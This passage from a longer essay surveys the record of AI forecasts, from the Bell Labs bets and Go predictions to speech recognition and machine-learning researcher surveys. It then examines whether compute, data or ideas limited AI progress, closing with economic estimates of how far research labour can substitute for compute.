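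In March 1995, Jackel and Vapnik, colleagues at Bell Labs, made two bets, each for a dinner, with LeCun as a witness. Jackel lost his bet that by March 2000 researchers would have clear conditions and bounds explaining why large neural networks trained on large datasets worked well. Vapnik lost his bet that by March 2005 no one in their right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995.

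In his bet, Jackel overestimated how quickly theory would develop, but this made little difference to the success of neural networks. Vapnik's bet was the more consequential mistake, because he expected methods with good mathematical guarantees to replace those without them. Bell Labs already had evidence that a larger network kept improving with more data, and this improvement mattered more to the later revival than any guarantee.

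### Hsu and the hundred years

In July 1997 the New York Times reported a forecast by Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go enthusiast, that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. A foundation in Taiwan was offering $1.4 million until 2000 for a program that could beat a human champion, and programmers hoped the offer would be extended by another century or two.

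Ten years later, Hsu predicted a champion-level machine within a decade. His argument went as follows:

1. A Go player has about 200 moves to choose from, so a full search 12 moves ahead would be enormous. Standard pruning cuts the effective number of choices to about its square root.
2. A further trick, null-move pruning, gives the opponent two moves in a row. If the position still looks good, the program can abandon that line early. Hsu thought this would cut the number of choices to about the fourth root, which is less than four.
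3. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then search 12 moves ahead in Go. But it would also have to work out which groups of stones were safe, which might take 1,000 to a million extra positions each time it scored the board.
4. Because fights in Go are usually local, the program could save the result of one and reuse it elsewhere in the search.
5. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, 480 such chips would add another factor of 100, and ten years of better chips another 100.

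The total is a million times Deep Blue's speed, or about 200 trillion positions a second. Hsu's gut feeling was that one trillion would be enough.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Hsu's predicted date was right by either standard, but AlphaGo did not use his method. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, so even Hsu's lower figure was millions of times more than it needed. Its neural networks compensated for the smaller search. Nobody has shown that Hsu's machine would have played at that level.

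Hsu correctly expected faster hardware to matter a great deal, while leading Go programmers dismissed brute force. Brundage (2016) notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2200 on its smallest hardware to well over 3000 on its largest, or from amateur to professional strength. Brundage doubted that the same algorithms could have produced a superhuman player 10 or 20 years earlier. Hsu foresaw the growth in computing power, but not that its most valuable use would be training networks.

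The New York Times article that carried Hut's forecast gave a better diagnosis, explaining that experts judge a position by recognising patterns, a skill programmers found very hard to capture. AlphaGo's networks supplied much the same skill. Yet the date in the article was wrong by about 80 years, even though a forecaster with the wrong method had got it right. Hut could not have known that networks able to learn the patterns were 15 years away.

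The 1997 bet between Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur Go player, and the programmer Darren Cook was narrower and came closer. They staked $1,000 on whether a program could beat Tromp in a match by the end of 2010. Tromp won the match that December four games to none, but in January 2012 he lost a rematch to another program, Zen, three games to one. The bet had a known opponent and a fixed date, and both sides had a good idea of how strong programs were.

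Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had restarted progress in 2006, told a reporter in 2014 that beating the best players might take ten years, though he disliked making predictions. People later quoted this as the general view of experts, but Brundage found no rigorous survey behind that claim. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. At another meeting, specialists in game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and far more hardware than its rivals. Coulom's estimate may have been reasonable for the small groups that had written Go programs until then, but he did not account for a change in budget.

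### Speech researchers' receding dates

Roger Moore, who had calculated how many hours of speech a recogniser would need to match people, also collected forecasts. Every six years since 1997, attendees at a leading speech recognition workshop have given dates for the same 12 developments, or answered "never". Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, report these medians:

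| Survey | Respondents | All 12 developments | Recognition as accurate as an average human transcriber | Answers of "never", all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 2020 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 2030 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 2035 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 2030 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 2030 | 2% |

In the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, the expected date for the whole list moved 18 years further into the future. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that the most common answers in both surveys were about ten years ahead, and Moore sees strong evidence that people put most hard challenges a fixed distance into the future. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. The 1997 results were so negative that the organisers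 did not publish them, for fear of the effect on funders.

The pessimism peaked in 2009, the year a deep network set a record on the TIMIT phone recognition test. Opinions about hidden Markov models, the standard method, help to explain this. In 2003, 41 percent of respondents thought most recognisers would never abandon them, and 29 percent still thought so in 2009, though nobody did by 2021. Respondents who expected the field to keep a method that had almost stopped improving had good reason to expect slow progress.

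If Microsoft's 2017 result on telephone calls counts as human-level transcription, the 1997 respondents forecast a date only three years too late, while the 2009 respondents, with 12 more years of evidence, forecast one 18 years too late. The 2021 respondents evidently did not count it, since they still forecast 2030. Some dates moved later for reasons that had little to do with recognising speech. In 1997 respondents expected more than half of new PCs to have dictation software by 2000, but at the workshop they already wondered how many buyers would use it. The median date for routinely booking flights by voice moved from 2007 to 2032, probably because travellers had begun to book on the web.

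### Two surveys of machine-learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, so they asked when a program could beat the best players after training on only as many games as a human plays, about 50,000 for Lee. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to defeat the earlier AlphaGo. The question was about using data more efficiently, so the answers don't show whether experts foresaw AlphaGo.

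The respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students, in 33.8 years. They expected it to take 43.4 years to routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish. This task includes choosing the theorems and working without help, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge partly guided, does not quite meet the definition. But the hypothesis was much harder to prove than most theorems in those journals, and the proof came more than 30 years before the expected date.

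Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same question, and they gave a 50 percent chance within 122 years. Someone who had worked out what AI lacked and how fast the missing parts were coming should give similar answers to both.

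In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compares this survey with a repeat from 2022. By his count, the 2016 respondents were too early on six of the specific tasks and too late on another six. The 2022 respondents did much worse. All nine tasks that AI had achieved by the time he wrote came sooner than they expected, and eight came before the date by which they had given AI a 10 percent chance of success. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though one had beaten leading professionals in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, achieved five tasks they had expected to take four to ten years.

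Alexander found that the median date moved back three years between the surveys, half the time that had passed. He suspects that many respondents, like Moore's respondents, chose a number of years that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty. This works while progress is slow but fails when it speeds up. Language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, so AI forecasters underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

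The experts surveyed in 2016 may also have misjudged the constraints. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had moved faster than they expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. A plausible reason is that the internet held enormous amounts of text and code but very few records of robots at work, so larger networks had much more to learn from in text and coding than in robotics. Still, Levermore thought the experts had been fairly good at predicting which areas would progress fastest.

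### Which forecasts people remember

The failures in the table are famous partly because they make good stories. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and others who took part in the article complained of invented quotations. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. People seldom quote the rest of the passage, in which he expected humans to keep many jobs because machines would have a smaller advantage in them.

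Luke Muehlhauser, who checked these quotations for Open Philanthropy, also found more cautious forecasts that are rarely repeated. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated neural networks in the next decade or two, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He gave both compute and ideas as reasons: the simulations had a few thousand units at most, while the brain had billions, and nobody knew how to connect so many. His forecast was right. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 percent expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, and 27 percent expected it within 20.

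Selection also affects the statistics on AI forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. Of the 62 by experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This suggests that experts and non-experts were guessing in the same way. MIRI, the research institute whose contractors had collected the forecasts, later warned that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a date. Muehlhauser traced 46 of 65 forecasts in the collection to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. Shared habits of thought within these groups could have produced the pattern even if they weren't typical of researchers.

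Past forecasts are also hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that many were too vague to judge and few came with a stated confidence level. Dostert's "may well be" is an example, since he could deny having promised anything.

### How much was misdiagnosis?

Seven of the 11 forecasts in the table missed their dates, and the survey's date for mathematics looks far too late. Dostert, Simon, Moravec and Vapnik relied on a mistaken or incomplete view of the obstacle. Jackel, Hut, Coulom and the survey respondents seem mainly to have misjudged the speed of progress. Hsu predicted the right date but the wrong method. Misdiagnosis accounts for about half of the eight errors, though 11 famous cases are too few to give a reliable share.

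Larger collections of forecasts suggest that wrong explanations played a smaller role. A wrong theory of the bottleneck can't explain why forecasts change with the wording of the question, or why experts and amateurs make predictions equally far into the future. Ordinary overconfidence better explains why eight of nine events fell outside a range that should have contained most of them. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reached a similar view after studying five famous AI predictions. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. Wrong explanations probably matter most for the largest errors in a single field, such as the expectation that adding rules would solve machine translation, and less for ordinary differences of opinion.

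Forecasting may also be somewhat harder in AI than in other fields. According to Alexander, the combined forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions, compared with 1.25 on all 1,373 questions, though the AI questions may simply have been harder. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a 2021 analysis that found only weak and inconclusive evidence that the site's users expected AI to progress too quickly.

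A forecast can sometimes be nearly right without identifying what held a field back. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would surpass the best human players in four years. Brundage puts his error at one year. The trend had slowed by 2014, and anyone who updated the calculation then would have given a later date, because the trend did not reflect the neural networks and hundreds of graphics cards that a large company was about to apply to the problem.

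## Was compute always the underlying limit?

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what drives it. Many AI researchers think cheaper computing drove progress in every field. Others credit new datasets or better methods, and each side can point to real cases.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known argument for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods had been general ones that could use ever more computation. Hardware barely improves during a single research project, so researchers get quick gains by building in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available, but the built-in knowledge complicates the program and makes the extra computation harder to use. Sutton named search and learning as the two techniques that keep improving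 as compute grows, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Go only partly fits the rule. Programs full of hand-written patterns lost to programs that used search and learning, but extra compute alone helped little until Coulom and others found a way to combine random games with a search tree.

Speech recognition fits Sutton's argument less well. By 2000 the field was already doing what he recommends. It used a general statistical method that learned from data, and its computers got faster every year, but its error rate on telephone calls barely fell over the next decade. Researchers needed a different general method, and Sutton's advice doesn't explain how to recognise one. He mentions only in passing that researchers also had to find a good use for the extra computation.

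Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still putting their knowledge into these systems, only in different places. The designers of convolutional networks build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need many times more computation. People also choose the network's design and assemble its training data. Brooks wanted researchers to count all of this work as part of what a solution requires.

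Brooks added an example in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He wrote that speech recognisers typically receive sound that a program has already cut into short frames and split into frequency bands. Engineers developed this processing for telephone networks, to keep the parts of a voice that a listener needs.

Researchers have built less knowledge into their systems over time, as Sutton would expect. Deep speech networks did better with less-processed sound. Vision transformers drop most of what convolution builds in, and they overtook convolutional networks on ImageNet once researchers had enough compute and data. But Karpathy's miniature vision transformer did worse than the 1989 design. Built-in knowledge substitutes for compute and data and helps most when both are scarce, so building it in was a good choice in 1989.

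### Do ideas and data follow compute?

Sutton's rule is about which methods win, but MIT FutureTech argue that compute also largely determines when ideas and data arrive. Many of the ideas are old. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of an English text from the preceding ones, and how to score the predictions. Rosenblatt was discussing deep networks by 1962. With faster machines, researchers would have got impressive results sooner, learned which ideas were worth pursuing, and attracted more people and money. Data also depended on hardware, because the text on the internet depends on millions of people owning cheap computers. Even turning printed books into usable text requires character recognition, a form of AI that improves with compute.

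MIT FutureTech concedes that some key algorithms were missing. It quotes Widrow and Lehr's complaint about slow computers but leaves out their warning that faster computers would not be enough.

Their comparison of hardware with spending exaggerates the role of spending since 2012. They assume that investment in computing grew by a factor of 1.5 a year before 2012 and 4.3 a year since. Those are roughly the rates at which training compute grew, so these figures already include the benefit of faster chips. The error does not undermine their account of the earlier period, when researchers spent about the same on each experiment and nearly all the growth came from hardware.

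Computer Go offers some evidence that compute was the limit and some that ideas were. The matches that Bouzy and Helmstetter ran in 2003 would have taken days or weeks on a 1993 workstation, so faster computers probably made them more willing to try. But someone with a 1993 machine could have demonstrated Coulom's tree search on the small board, if they had thought of it.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each. Half could have been developed by someone limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips, or to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

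Many useful ideas therefore need little compute by today's standards. But eight H100s have a top speed of about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times that of ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997. Barnett's count also leaves out the larger models that made many of these ideas worth looking for.

### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer the best evidence that the value of an idea can depend on compute. Two of them also worked on the MIT FutureTech essay, so the two sources are not independent. An earlier study had estimated that new methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible:

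1. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed later improvements one at a time. Most saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9.
2. They trained Transformers and LSTM networks of many sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable part shrank in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute.
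3. They extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

Because of the small difference between the exponents, halving avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times more compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times more for an LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows 18-fold with each halving.

The second change that depends on scale is how to divide extra compute between a bigger network and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Kaplan advised spending most of it on a bigger network. Under their rule, ten times the compute calls for a network 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, that both should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2.

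| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to methods whose value grows with scale. Anson Ho, whose own study produced the 22,000 estimate, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the 88 percent figure extrapolates the results by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total saving would be 485 or 35,860 times, but the changes in the first two rows would still account for most of it.

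The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because Gundlach and colleagues found little published advice on training large ones. Better settings might narrow the gap. Neural translation, for instance, performed poorly on small datasets until Sennrich and Zhang changed the settings.

If the pattern holds, researchers with small computers would have underrated the Transformer but still seen a clear gain. In figures Ho gives from an earlier version of the paper, a Transformer needed 26 times less compute than an LSTM at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the size of the longest run on Bunyip, an Australian cluster from 2000. So a university group at that time could have benefited from the Transformer if it had known the idea and had enough training text.

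### Did breakthroughs wait for data?

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six famous successes.

| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | under 1 |
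| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms had been waiting for data.

Several rows of the table are questionable. It lists the 1994 result as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but Lippmann's 1997 comparison showed that machines were still far behind people. Deep Blue depended on specially built chess chips, and Sutton credits its victory to massive search. The table has no column for hardware, which might well have looked as new as the data.

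The ages of the algorithms and datasets are not comparable either. Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from a distant ancestor and each dataset from the version used. He dates GoogLeNet's algorithm from the convolutional networks of 1989, but GoogLeNet also used dropout, which was two years old at the time. If he had dated the algorithm from dropout, it would be newer than the data.

Most seriously, he chose only successes, and left out those that came long after their data became available. The Switchboard set of recorded telephone calls had been a standard test for 15 years when Microsoft's deep network made a large gain on it in 2011. AlphaGo learned from game records that other groups had already used, and AlphaGo Zero used no human games.

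Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI* takes a similar view of recent progress, crediting four breakthroughs to four new sources of data. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, and Transformers from web text. Chatbots then learned from people's ratings of their answers, and reasoning models from automatic checkers, such as calculators and the compilers that test code. The learning methods behind all four existed by the 1990s. The essay suggests that without Transformers, researchers might have used LSTMs on the same text.

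They might have, but by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate they would have needed hundreds of times more compute at the scale of 2023. The web also held plenty of text for years before anyone trained a Transformer on it. In that case, the field had the data but lacked a method that could use it and the chips to run that method.

A fairer test varies data and methods separately. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten mostly multiple-choice tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

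Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but Patel and Han put the combined gain at 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years, so the gains overlap. If both gains are measured from the 2019 models, the split depends on the order of the upgrades, as it did with Karpathy's digit reader. Upgrading the data first gives a factor of 12 from data and about 1.25 from recipes. Upgrading the recipes first gives 3.7 from recipes and about 4 from data.

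Patel and Han themselves doubt that better recipes mattered so little. They think the main value of new recipes was to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured on small models. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text too.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate the effect of data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, whose developers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions to raise its test scores. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 would do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no one tests.

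These results conflict less than they seem to. The period Gundlach and colleagues study starts in 2012 and so includes the switch to Transformers, while Patel and Han's starts after it. Gundlach and colleagues also gave every network the same text, so they could not detect gains from better data.

### Better methods on the same machines

In several experiments, ideas or engineering brought large gains with nearly the same compute. Microsoft's seven-layer speech network made about a quarter fewer errors than a single-layer network with as many weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM solved a memory task on which the standard method had failed completely.

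Engineering can make as much difference as a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger Transformers with plain gradient descent when each step used more than 128 examples. Others have since found that, with the right settings, plain gradient descent comes close to Adam, the newer method that most researchers prefer. Some improvements also don't change the FLOP count. For example, FlashAttention, a program that uses a chip's memory more efficiently, does the same arithmetic in less time.

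Supporters of the compute explanation can reply that researchers found these improvements only because fast machines let them try many variations. That is plausible for settings and network designs, but it fits LSTM less well. Hochreiter worked out mathematically in 1991 why the error signal faded, and the tasks used to confirm his analysis were tiny.

### Fields that did not take off

Each of the rules so far is based mainly on successes. Researchers still discuss neural networks, computer Go, speech recognition and machine translation partly because all four eventually worked. Compute became far cheaper before each success, but it also became cheaper for every project that failed.

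Cyc, a database of common sense that Doug Lenat began in 1984, is a useful contrast. Lenat decided that people would have to enter by hand the knowledge that computers lacked, such as the fact that parents are older than their children. His staff spent decades writing millions of facts and rules in a logical language, and he led the project until his death in 2023. Cyc found some commercial uses but never acquired general common sense.

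Few researchers have had as long as Cyc's to supply the input they thought was missing. Computers became many thousands of times faster over that period, but Cyc gained little because its knowledge grew only as fast as people could write it. Cyc fits Sutton's rule better than any of the successes do. But it is a single case, and a supporter could answer that the database never grew large enough.

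Like Bar-Hillel on translation, Lenat was right that machines lacked this knowledge but misjudged how they would get it. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of it from ordinary text.

Robot dexterity is still an unsolved problem, so people judging what limits it don't have the benefit of hindsight. Brooks wrote in 2025 that researchers had been trying to give robots skilled hands for more than 60 years. Companies building humanoid robots were betting that the missing input was video of people using their hands. Brooks thought the robots also needed data on touch and force, and he called the hope of human-like dexterity within decades "pure fantasy thinking". His own company sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids.

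Companies are trying out humanoid robots in car factories. This is progress, but the work is simpler than the tasks Brooks had in mind, such as buttoning a shirt, so it does not yet show which side is right about the missing input.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

Economists now ask a version of the old question about AI research itself. If AI systems could do the work of many more researchers, would progress speed up, or would a shortage of compute for experiments hold it back? The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose research labour grows 100-fold, compute stays fixed, and the two inputs start out equally important:

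| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| 0 | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, 2.58 and roughly zero. Whitfill and Wu inferred them from how four AI companies changed their compute per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. With an elasticity of 2.58, a company should use about six times as much compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves. The lower estimate comes from a model in which experiments must grow along with the largest models, so each useful experiment becomes more expensive even as chips get cheaper.

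Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also had to assume that every company always spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This matters most for the lower estimate, because the assumption determines how many large experiments a company can run.

Theoretical work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes, but does not measure, that the tasks that make up AI research are complements. Cunningham and colleagues judge the existing evidence inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

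Sometimes compute was the limit, and sometimes ideas were. Ellis's speech group in Berkeley needed up to three weeks of machine time for each of its largest networks, so extra researchers would have had little to run their experiments on. Go programmers had more and more compute between 1993 and 2003, but it helped them little without the idea of a search tree. In the short run, adding more of one input did little without more of the other. Over longer periods, people found ways around the shortage, as when better training methods let KataGo use far less compute than DeepMind had.

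Economists cannot use the historical record to measure how far research labour can substitute for compute, because compute, data, knowledge and the number of researchers usually rose together. None of the four fields ever had a hundredfold increase in research labour while its computers stayed the same.
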